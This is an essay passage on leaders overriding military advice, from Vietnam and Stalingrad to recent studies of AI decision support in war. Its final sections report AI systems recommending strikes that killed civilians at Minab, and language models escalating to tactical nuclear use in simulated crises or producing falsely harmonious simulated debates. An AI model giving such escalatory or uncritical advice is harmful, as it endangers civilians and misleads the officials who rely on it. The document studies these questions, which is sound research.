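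As president, Reagan sent marines to Beirut as peacekeepers, with an unclear mission that his Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, had opposed. In October 1983 a truck bomb killed 241 American servicemen there. In November 1984 Weinberger set out six tests for sending troops into combat in a speech that became known as the Weinberger doctrine. He said the United States should fight only for vital interests, and then wholeheartedly and with the clear intention of winning. It should define its political and military objectives and keep reassessing whether its forces match them. It should also have reasonable assurance of support from the public and Congress, and use force only as a last resort.

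Most of the doctrine's tests concern whether to fight at all. Applied strictly in 1965, they would probably have kept Johnson out of Vietnam rather than freed him to bomb Hanoi. People often read the doctrine as a promise to leave generals alone, and its demand for wholehearted commitment does come close to Huntington's division of labour. But it also demands constant reassessment, which requires leaders to keep questioning a war after it starts. George Shultz, Reagan's Secretary of State, objected that a country which fights only when sure of public support and ready to commit fully will have trouble using limited force to back its diplomacy.

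### How free were the generals in 1991?

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the war to expel it seemed to follow the doctrine. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had been Weinberger's military assistant. When the bombing began in January 1991, President George H. W. Bush promised that American troops would not have to fight "with one hand tied behind their back". The air campaign lasted about six weeks and the ground war 100 hours. Bush announced afterwards that the country had "kicked the Vietnam syndrome once and for all", and many people concluded that it had won because the politicians had not interfered.

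Bush and his civilian advisers had questioned the army's plans before the Gulf War. In October 1990 staff officers of General Norman Schwarzkopf, the commander in the region, briefed them on a ground attack that went more or less straight at the Iraqi defences. Schwarzkopf thought he lacked the troops for anything better. The civilians were dismayed, and Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, set up a small team to develop an alternative through Iraq's western desert. Powell and Schwarzkopf disliked that scheme, but the argument helped to produce a wide flanking attack from the west, and Bush roughly doubled the number of troops to carry it out. This was the kind of probing Cohen recommends, and the soldiers still drew up the final plan. Cheney had also dismissed the head of the air force, General Michael Dugan, in September for discussing bombing plans with reporters.

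Civilians intervened again once the war began. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel, hoping to draw it in and split the Arab states from the coalition. Schwarzkopf considered the Scuds militarily unimportant, but Cheney insisted on a major effort to find the launchers, and commanders diverted aircraft from other targets. The air force's postwar survey, which Cohen directed, could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher. The hunt was a waste in purely military terms, but the visible effort helped Washington persuade Israel to stay out of the war. An airman's ability to judge the odds of finding a launcher did not equip him to judge the value of keeping Israel out.

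On 13 February American bombs hit a bunker in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad that the planners believed was a command post, killing hundreds of civilians sheltering inside. Afterwards Powell began reviewing proposed targets in the city himself, and few raids on central Baghdad followed. A general in Washington was now restricting the bombing, much as Johnson had done as president.

The generals had the most freedom at the end of the war. Bush asked Powell and Schwarzkopf whether it was time to stop, and both agreed. The fighting ended on 28 February with much of Iraq's Republican Guard intact. Washington then gave Schwarzkopf little political guidance for the ceasefire talks at Safwan on 3 March. An Iraqi general asked to fly helicopters because so many roads and bridges were unusable, and Schwarzkopf agreed. The Iraqi army used them that month against the Shia and Kurdish uprisings that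 Bush had encouraged.

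## Since the 1990s: judging whether an override caused a defeat

The hands-tied thesis, like every claim that an override caused a defeat, depends on a *counterfactual*, a reasoned claim about what would have happened had one decision been different. Paulus did not break out of Stalingrad, for example, so there are no records of how a breakout would have gone. The British historian E. H. Carr dismissed counterfactual questions as parlour games, because a writer can pick the turning point and then invent a sequel to suit his opinions. Since the 1990s political scientists have tried to answer that complaint with rules for counterfactual arguments.

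### Changing one decision

Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed the best-known rules for counterfactual arguments in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). Levy (2015) revised them in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* for explaining single events. A historian starts by naming the decision to change and the result to explain. "If Hitler had listened to his generals" is too vague because his generals disagreed with one another. "If Hitler had let Paulus break out on 24 November, most of the Sixth Army's men would have escaped" is specific enough to dispute.

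Adding detail makes a story sound more convincing but less likely to be true. Suppose a breakout needed the fuel to last, the Soviet ring to give way and the men to survive the march. If each step had a 70 per cent chance once the one before it had succeeded, the chance of all three would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. If the survivors then had to hold the southern front, also with a 70 per cent chance, the overall chance would fall to 24 per cent. For this reason Levy trusts claims about the next few weeks far more than claims about the rest of a war.

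The change should also be small, ideally something that nearly happened. Levy's example is a slightly different count in Florida in 2000, which would have made Al Gore president. The halt order before Moscow meets this condition well, because a day earlier Hitler had seemed ready to allow the retreat. Rolling Thunder is a poor fit, because for Johnson to accept the Chiefs' twelve-week plan, a historian has to imagine him without his fear of China, and such a president would have decided other things differently too. Levy does not count a change as small if the leader rejected the option because he expected its harms to outweigh its benefits. This works better as a caution than as a strict rule, since leaders usually reject advice for exactly this reason and strict use would disqualify most overrides.

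The assumptions then have to be consistent with each other. Robert Fogel, an economic historian, estimated how the American economy would have grown without railways, and supposed that cars would have come sooner. Jon Elster objected that a society able to build cars could have built railways. Counterfactuals about Kiev can make the same mistake if they withdraw Kirponos's armies from the bulge in early September but leave German plans unchanged. Guderian would hardly have kept trying to encircle ground the Soviets had already left. He might have turned back towards Moscow weeks earlier, in better weather, though he would also have met some of the men Kirponos had saved.

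Changing one event can also leave the eventual outcome the same. Many accounts treat the Viet Cong attack on the American base at Pleiku in February 1965 as a cause of the escalation in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, compared Pleikus to streetcars because another would soon come along. Similarly, the armies that Stalin might have saved at Kiev could have been lost soon afterwards, because in October the Germans surrounded several more Soviet armies at Vyazma and Briansk.

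Levy warns that a player in American football who drops the winning pass in the last minute has not necessarily lost the game, because dozens of earlier plays brought the team to that point. In November 1942 Hitler refused the last option that might have saved the Sixth Army. But that decision mattered so much only because he had already divided the summer offensive and left weak allies to guard the army's flanks.

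Careful people can follow all these rules and still disagree. Most writers assume that a President Gore would not have invaded Iraq. Frank Harvey examined the views of Gore and his likely advisers, the state of public opinion and the failures of American intelligence, and concluded that Gore probably would have invaded. Levy advises testing such rival accounts against each other, which at least shows what each side has to assume.

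### Knowing how it ended

Knowing the outcome also makes it hard to judge a decision fairly. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students in Jerusalem a short passage about a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Twenty students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 33.8 per cent chance on average. Another twenty, whose passage ended with a sentence reporting that the British had won, gave it 57.2 per cent. False reports also raised estimates. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38.4 per cent, against 21.3 per cent among those who had read no result.

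Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events, and the reported outcome seemed more likely every time, by 10.8 percentage points on average. This effect, called *hindsight bias*, also changed which facts the students thought important. Those who believed the British had won gave much more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses than those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

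Readers of military history do the same with warnings. Tupikov's telegram from Kiev, which predicted catastrophe in a couple of days, now looks like the warning Stalin should have believed. Volsky's letter a year later, which predicted disaster at Stalingrad, is a curiosity because his attack succeeded. Stalin had to judge each warning before he knew whether it was right.

In a second experiment Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of a project that tracks replications, lists a successful attempt to repeat his work, with 890 participants in 2021, and failed attempts in 2024 and 2025.

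*Outcome bias* is a separate error, in which people think worse of a decision because it turned out badly, even when they know the odds the decision-maker faced. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told participants about a doctor who went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. Participants rated the doctor's thinking more highly when the patient lived than when he died. That first experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692 and found the same bias.

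Soldiers also judge decisions by their outcomes. Lipshitz (1989), in *Either a medal or a corporal*, asked Israeli officers to judge a commander who either obeyed his orders or disobeyed them to do what the situation called for. The officers thought either choice was more justified when it had succeeded. Guderian and Hoepner probably owe some of their reputation for disobeying Hitler outside Moscow to the army's survival.

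Leaders can make the same mistake about themselves. In ChinaTalk's *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, the political scientist Tyler Jost says that leaders may take the success that brought them to power as proof of their good judgement. His interviewer points to Hitler, whose gambles in the 1930s often succeeded even though his generals had thought them too risky.

### Six campaigns compared

The same questions give quite different answers for the six campaigns.

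| Campaign | Advice at the time | Likely result of following it | Other causes of the outcome | Confidence that the override was decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dardanelles, 1915 | Ships might force the strait slowly, if the navy could break off; most admirals would have preferred an army as well | A halt after 18 March, or a later joint attack that might also have failed | Mines and hidden howitzers; Kitchener's late and small force | Very low: Churchill pressed his admirals but did not overrule them |
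| Norway, 1940 | The Chiefs backed nearly every change of plan; Mackesy refused an early assault on Narvik | Little change overall; a steadier plan might have taken Narvik weeks earlier | German air power and surprise; no supreme commander; the collapse of France | Very low |
| Kiev, 1941 | Withdraw east of the Dnepr | Kiev lost, but much of the army group saved | Failed Soviet attacks on Guderian's flank; bad roads | High for the armies, low for the city |
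| Moscow, December 1941 | Retreat 60 to 90 miles | A new line without much of the artillery, or a rout | Half-trained Soviet troops; Stalin's scattered offensive; German officers who evaded the order | Low to moderate that it saved the army |
| Stalingrad, November 1942 | Break out at once (Weichs, Paulus, Richthofen) or wait for relief (Manstein) | An early breakout saves many men and loses most heavy weapons | The divided offensive; weak flanks; lack of fuel | Fairly high for the army, low for the war |
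| Rolling Thunder, 1965–1968 | Attack 94 targets in about twelve weeks | More damage and fewer airmen lost, but Hanoi probably fights on | The enemy's small need for outside supplies; the ground strategy in the South | Low for the war, moderate for American air losses |

Kiev and Stalingrad are the only cases where there is a good argument that the override itself destroyed an army. In both, a leader refused to let troops leave a place that the enemy was surrounding or had just surrounded. Within days of such a refusal, the troops can no longer get out, so the leader cannot correct it. In Norway, a bad order could do a great deal of harm and still leave time to issue a different one a few days later.

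The low ratings for longer campaigns may partly reflect how little anyone can prove about them. A historian can trace a refused retreat from the telegram that forbade it to the soldiers taken prisoner, but cannot do the same for a decision about which oilfields to attack, even if that decision did more damage. Moscow also belongs in the comparison, because anyone who blames leaders for the overrides that failed ought to consider crediting them when an army survives.

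The rating for Rolling Thunder is the most open to dispute. A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books thinks the Joint Chiefs were absolutely right in 1965 that the risk of Chinese or Soviet intervention was low, and that American troops could easily have invaded the North and destroyed its government. An invasion would have been a much larger change than a faster bombing campaign. It would also have depended on China staying out of the war as an American army approached its border, and China had intervened in Korea in that situation.

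### Which cases people remember

The way famous cases are selected is a deeper problem than bias in judging each one. Suppose leaders override their commanders 100 times and 30 of those decisions end badly, while they accept advice 900 times and 270 of those decisions end badly. The failure rate is 30 per cent either way, but someone who collects only the disasters that followed an override will find 30 cases and may conclude that overriding generals loses wars.

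People who admire strong leaders can make the opposite selection. Reason's *Command Performances*, a review of Cohen's *Supreme Command*, criticises the book for giving no general rule to explain why Lincoln was right and Hitler wrong, except that one won and the other lost. Who counts as a winner also depends on how long after the war the historian judges the result. The Claremont reviewer doubts that Clemenceau succeeded, because the peace he made lasted only twenty years, and criticises Ben-Gurion for settling for less than Israel might have won in 1948.

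President John F. Kennedy's decision during the Cuban missile crisis is the best-known override that people defend. In October 1962 the Joint Chiefs unanimously wanted to bomb the missile sites that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade. The Soviet leader, Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

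Americans later learned that the Soviet force in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons and was about four times as large as they had estimated. These facts make an attack look far more dangerous than Kennedy could have known, and part of his reputation rests on them. But his decision to blockade was sound given what he did know, because he could still order an air strike later, and an air strike could not be undone.

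George W. Bush's reinforcement of Iraq, the "surge", is a more mixed case. In January 2007 he announced that he was sending five more brigades. General George Casey, the commander in Baghdad, had wanted to hand the fighting over to Iraqi forces, and the Joint Chiefs worried about the strain on the army. But some soldiers supported Bush, including the retired general Jack Keane and General David Petraeus, who replaced Casey.

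American deaths in Iraq fell from about 900 in 2007 to just over 300 in 2008, and Iraqi deaths also fell sharply. The surge was only one of the causes. Sunni tribes in the western province of Anbar had begun turning against al-Qaeda in 2006, and in August 2007 the Shia leader Muqtada al-Sadr ordered his militia to stop fighting. The extra troops probably helped the revolt spread, because they could protect people who changed sides. The surge can fairly be counted as an override that worked for a year or two. Whether it worked for longer depends on how one explains the Islamic State's capture of Mosul in 2014, which is hard to trace back to the surge because so many other events came in between.

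Germany in the First World War is the strongest case of deference that failed. In December 1916 Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the chief of the naval staff, calculated that submarines attacking without warning could sink 600,000 tons of shipping a month, and that this would force Britain to make peace within five months. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg feared that the campaign would bring the United States into the war, but he gave way in January 1917 when the admirals and generals insisted.

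That spring the submarines sank roughly as much shipping as Holtzendorff had promised. Britain did not make peace, and the United States declared war in April. Holtzendorff was right about tonnage, a technical matter, but wrong about how a government and its people would react to losing it. Germany might have lost anyway, but Bethmann Hollweg had correctly seen the main danger, yet deferred to men who knew more about ships.

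Evidence from recent wars is seldom this good. In September 2022 American officials told The New York Times that Vladimir Putin had rejected his commanders' requests to withdraw from Kherson, a city in southern Ukraine on the far side of the Dnieper from Russia. Commentators soon compared him to Hitler. But the officials were anonymous, and no Russian order or minutes have appeared to confirm their account.

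If the report is true, Putin eventually changed his mind. On 9 November General Sergei Surovikin recommended a withdrawal on Russian television, and the defence minister approved it. Two days later Russia said that all its troops, more than 30,000, had crossed the river. A two-month delay may have led to more deaths and tied up units that Russia needed elsewhere. But Putin did not lose the army at Kherson, so the case is quite unlike Stalingrad.

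Cases in which a leader deferred to sound military advice and won leave the fewest stories, because there was no quarrel for anyone to record in a diary. Stalin's acceptance of delay before Kursk is an exception, famous mainly because it was out of character.

### What comparative studies measure

Researchers can avoid some of these problems in larger studies by choosing the cases before looking at the results. *The Dictator's Army* (Talmadge 2015) compares two pairs of opponents, North and South Vietnam and Iran and Iraq. None was a democracy, and political leaders intervened heavily in all four armies, so the amount of intervention could not explain why some units fought so much better than others.

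Talmadge's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (2011), argues that leaders helped their armies when they promoted officers for competence, demanded realistic training, left decisions to commanders in the field and encouraged them to share information. Leaders weakened their armies by promoting for loyalty, restricting training and communication, and making decisions themselves. South Vietnam's leaders mostly followed the harmful practices, but less so with their 1st Division, which fought about as well as the North Vietnamese. In 1986 Saddam Hussein adopted more of the helpful practices for Iraq's Republican Guard, though he kept tight control of it. Within two years it had won a series of quick battles that ended the war with Iran. His army later declined again, and *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (2013), also by Talmadge, attributes this to his changing view of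 the threats he faced.

This is good evidence against detailed control and against Huntington's belief that armies fight best when politicians leave them alone. It has less bearing on overrides, because Talmadge was explaining how well armies fight rather than whether they win. She counts Hitler's army among the effective ones despite his personal control, but an army whose leader forbids it to leave a pocket can fight skilfully there for two months and still lose.

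In *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, Narang and Talmadge (2018) studied victory and defeat directly. Earlier researchers had often measured relations between leaders and soldiers by counting recent coups. By that measure, the United States and Iraq looked the same in 1991, though Iraq had avoided coups because Saddam purged any officer who might attempt one. Narang and Talmadge instead coded answers to thirteen questions about each country that fought an interstate war in a period of roughly a century, including whether its leaders and officers had a regular forum for exchanging information.

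They found that states whose rulers organised the army to prevent coups, or used it heavily at home, were substantially less likely to win. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs*, armies that excluded officers for reasons other than merit were about three times as likely to lose. Other weaknesses may explain some of that link, because a ruler who fears his own officers often has a divided country as well. However, *Civil-Military Relations and Heterogeneity in Foreign Military Force* (2026) describes the wider cross-national findings on civil-military relations and the use of force abroad as mixed.

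Tyler Jost's *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) comes closest to addressing how leaders use advice. Jost classified the national security institutions of 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. In the type he calls integrated, defence, diplomatic and intelligence officials advise the leader together and can check one another's claims. In siloed institutions, each group reports to the leader separately, and in fragmented ones, the leader mostly shuts them all out. According to Mastro's *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2025), Jost's main result is that leaders with integrated institutions achieved their aims in international crises more often than other leaders did. She thinks his most important finding is that the type of institution predicts a country's decisions in a crisis better than whether the country is a democracy.

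Jost puts Johnson's Tuesday lunches among the siloed arrangements. His Asian cases, which both ended in defeat, show opposite failures in how leaders used military advice. Before India's war with China in 1962, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru pushed his defence advisers aside in favour of civilians. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, approved his army's operation at Kargil, in Kashmir, without any institution that could help him test what the generals told him.

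Jost also argues that leaders put up with bad arrangements because well-informed officials who talk to one another can embarrass or even remove a leader. A leader who distrusts his officials may therefore prefer to know less. Mastro objects that the book sometimes treats the officials' information as clearer than it was. Officials are often uncertain too, and a leader who receives an accurate report can still misread it to fit what he already believes.

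None of these studies counts overrides. A president with integrated institutions may reject advice as often as a dictator who sees his generals one at a time, and Jost's data would not show it. His results do support probing military advice, because they suggest that leaders do better when several well-informed people can challenge the same claim in front of them. To find out whether overrides help or hurt, researchers would need to sample wartime decisions without knowing their outcomes, including decisions where the leader agreed with the commanders, and record what the commanders advised in each.

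## 2022–2026: how people accept and reject AI advice in war

Researchers can test by experiment how people respond to AI advice, whereas nobody can rerun the decisions of November 1942 with different advisers. They can give hundreds of people the same kind of recommendation, make it right for some and wrong for others, and count who follows it. Since 2022 they have run such experiments on students, cadets and soldiers. Meanwhile, the American military has begun using AI recommendations on a large scale, above all in the war that the United States and Israel started against Iran on 28 February 2026.

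### Maven and the war on Iran

The Pentagon's best-known AI decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, built on software from the American data company Palantir. It combines intelligence from many sources and uses machine learning, including image recognition, to pick out possible targets. Staff can then plan a strike in the same program by clicking and dragging, which takes minutes instead of hours or days, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that before the war with Iran, one army corps used Maven with twenty people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in Iraq. Senior officials told reporters that in Iran the system identified the most important targets and helped to choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*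 (Klare, 2026).

With Maven's help, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Johnson's White House authorised 22 fixed targets in North Vietnam in all of 1966. A president who spent two minutes on each of a thousand targets would need more than 33 hours, so a president could not control strikes at this pace in the detail that Johnson did. Anyone else would also struggle to look closely at each target.

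Maven also ran Claude, a large language model (a program that reads and writes text) made by the AI company Anthropic. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) wrote in March that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The two accounts may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest becomes a target once an officer accepts it.

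In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined Maven's early use in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after the system was introduced. The timing alone doesn't prove that Maven caused the increase, but the finding doesn't support advocates' expectation that AI would make targeting more accurate.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported that two cruise missiles killed 157 people, 123 of them children (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Other counts are somewhat higher. Within two weeks, an American official said a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). In early July, the administration had still not directly accepted blame (Associated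 Press, 2026).

Reporters have established much of how the mistake began. The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016, and by 2026 it had its own website (Air Force Times). An American analyst flagged the changes in 2019. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, investigators found that others missed the analyst's note and that the military's computer systems did not share information. The target records still listed the building as a military site.

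The role of AI is disputed. According to EconoTimes's account of a Bloomberg investigation, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day, and that some staff at Central Command, the American headquarters for the region, had trusted its recommendations too much. The officials who spoke to The New York Times in March thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed ordinary human error, and Semafor's sources also blamed people.

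These accounts can mostly be reconciled. People failed to correct a record, software turned the record into a recommendation, and other people accepted that recommendation. The remaining disagreement is about how much the software mattered. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the site was military unless they compared old and new satellite pictures. Officers drawing up the list by hand from the same record might well have chosen the school too.

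The better argument against the system is that it may have left too little time for checking. Bloomberg reported that Maven cut the work of listing targets from hours to minutes. It also reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, which it linked to staff cuts. Somebody with an hour to examine that building might have noticed the wall. This counterfactual is fairly weak without knowing what reviewers would have done with the hour, but it would explain how software could contribute to the mistake without malfunctioning.

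David Petraeus, the retired general who commanded the surge in Iraq, said in October that he believes a person made the final decision to attack, according to EconoTimes. He is probably right, since Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision. But a person can make the final decision with no practical way to tell that the recommendation is wrong.

The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its investigation, which it had not done by late November. Central Command received the findings in April, and an official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes, according to Egypt Independent. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and begun using more AI to verify intelligence (The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026)). The software could catch a new wall if it compares satellite pictures, but it could repeat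 the old error if it only checks one database against another.

### Picking targets and advising a leader

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that these systems are meant to produce as many valuable targets as possible, and do not address whether more strikes bring victory. He thinks leaders have confused hitting more targets with winning. Nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few tankers were getting through the Strait of Hormuz. The air force and navy made a similar mistake over North Vietnam when they measured their effort in sorties.

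Recommending a target is also a different task from advising a president whether to start a war. Someone can check whether a building is a school, but advice on going to war combines forecasts that nobody can check in time with judgements about what is worth risking, which even Huntington left to politicians. There is much less evidence about strategic advice from AI, and it comes mostly from opinion surveys, a workshop and simulated crises.

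The people in these studies were cadets, young members of the public, soldiers, officers at war colleges and policy experts. None was a head of government. A prime minister has more power than any of them to ignore a recommendation and less time to examine it, and might receive it in a staff paper that doesn't mention that software wrote the first draft.

### Cadets and aircraft

In the most detailed of these experiments, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. In each of ten rounds, a cadet saw a picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadet could keep or change the first answer. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively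 tested or still in testing.

In 2022, two of the researchers had surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. For comparison, the team used the 702 respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
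| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets showed less than half as much *automation bias*, which means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, on both measures. The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of rounds, not of people, and they include rounds in which the AI was right and this mistake was impossible. The last row covers only rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

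Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training helps explain this, but do not claim to have proved it. The public took the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. They also scored 52 per cent in practice on a question with two possible answers, which is little better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. However, practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against guessing as the explanation.

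The experiment is weaker evidence of *algorithm aversion*, which means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Kahn and colleagues warn that people who kept their first answer may have been confident in it rather than distrustful of the AI. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 rounds should have included AI advice. The researchers counted 516, so their total also seems to include rounds in which a cadet was right from the start and the AI merely agreed. A cadet who sensibly kept a correct answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The result therefore does not show that future officers discard nearly half the good advice they get from machines.

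The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was supposedly well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, but hardly distinguished between AI and human advisers. The public barely reacted to either description. In this experiment, the description of testing did not indicate accuracy, because the researchers assigned errors at random and the "tested" advisers were wrong just as often. In a real headquarters, it would be sensible to consider how well an adviser had been tested, provided the testing was honest.

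A system's good performance can make people careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors with constantly accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Their example of the opposite error is the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

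### Israeli soldiers and a copy of a real system

*Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026) describes a more realistic test. The researchers rebuilt the screens and functions of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike was likely to cause high collateral damage.

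According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, both experiments compared AI recommendations with those of human analysts, so "aversion" here seems to mean trusting the AI less than a person. Unlike a picture of an aircraft, a strike scenario has no correct answer to check against, so the result does not show whether the reluctant soldiers were wrong. Where many civilians might die, reluctance may have been the better response.

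The finding is surprising because reports from Gaza described the opposite. Another commenter quotes the paper's mention of reports that operators approved suggestions from Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those early reports were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders chose to accept. If so, experiments on individual soldiers can miss the most important decision. A cautious analyst will still approve bad targets if the rules allow a certain error rate, and testing the analyst for bias would not reveal the cause. The commenter also wonders whether soldiers behave more carefully when they know researchers are watching.

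In the second experiment the soldiers saw some of the information behind each recommendation. This reduced their aversion and, according to the abstract, made them evaluate the advice more thoughtfully. Greater acceptance is an improvement only if the advice is good, so explanations need to help soldiers tell good advice from bad. But Kahn and colleagues point to research in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow made misplaced trust more likely.

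### War colleges and a crisis over Taiwan

Two studies examine advice closer to the kind a leader would receive. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who go on to help write policy and strategy. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies features of the descriptions people read to find out which features change their opinions. The officers trusted AI in strategic deliberations more when its use was non-lethal and precise, when people kept some control over it, and when there was international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission.

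Lushenko takes this as evidence against scholars who say that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. But it only shows what officers say they would trust, and people who describe careful standards in a survey may not apply them when they are tired. He also suggests that some people may trust AI because they see others doing so, and that commanders may influence their attitudes. If so, a leader known to like the system might hear few doubts about it.

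In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, held a workshop about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes how the experts there responded to a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences. Before accepting or rejecting its proposals, they wanted to know how the system worked and why it made its recommendations, and to compare these with the opinions of others in the room. This was probing in Churchill's sense, but it took time, and Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that AI might slow decisions down.

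They also saw how the opposite could happen. One expert compared having the AI at the table to having Henry Kissinger there, meaning that junior people might hesitate to contradict it, particularly when time was short. The department that built the system might also gain influence over the others, because its assumptions would shape the advice. If the Defense Department owned the best system, presidents might hear a more military view of a crisis without anyone having argued for it.

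The workshop was a discussion, with no control group and no real AI that could make mistakes. Experts who know they are attending a workshop on AI are also more likely than most people to ask questions about it. The workshop therefore shows that informed people can think of good questions, but not how often a cabinet would ask them.

### What language models recommend

The quality of the advice matters as much as how people respond to it. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave the same fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to three OpenAI models. The teams chose from 21 actions to recommend to the president. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but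 GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let an AI-enabled weapon select targets.

Oddly, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels when the researchers added the president's instructions, which put protecting American lives first and avoiding escalation third. The researchers also had the models simulate the discussion within each team, and the simulated discussions had a "farcical harmony". A staff that used such a model to rehearse a debate would have heard very little disagreement. In a separate test, describing the imaginary players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the models chose. These models are now several generations old, so their particular preferences matter less than the variation between models.

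Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, found even larger differences. He gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, 640 versions of a decision about military intervention, 100 times each, and asked for a score from 0 (definitely do not invade) to 100 (definitely invade). The average was 35. Strong public support at home raised the score by about 26 points and good odds of victory by about 23, while heavy civilian casualties lowered it by only 6. In the same test, GPT-4o averaged 2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 averaged 39. A leader could have received substantially different advice from two OpenAI models.

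The question gave the odds of victory, and the model could not check them. In 1941 German intelligence estimated the Red Army at less than half its real strength. A model given that estimate would presumably have favoured invasion for the same reason the generals did.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had newer AI models manage simulated nuclear crises. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports that the models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind intended for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the simulations. League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, expected the same result in their own game but did not see it at first.

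League and Dawson's game set two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, against each other over a disputed border. In the first version, the models chose their own aims and avoided war, but staged nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again backed down, this time without demonstrations. In the third, Red had instructions to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models began using nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suggest that the goal of the game, rather than any disposition in the models, may produce the escalation. Others blame the text the models learned from, which contains more about deterrence and coercion than about calming a crisis.

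League and Dawson played each version only a few times and say they cannot decide between these explanations. Their game also let the models describe any move they liked, while Payne's offered a menu. The change between their second and third versions is more informative, because they say the new element was the goal. If a larger study confirms this effect, the politician who writes the goal will strongly influence the AI's advice, as Churchill influenced Carden's when he asked about forcing the Dardanelles "by ships alone".

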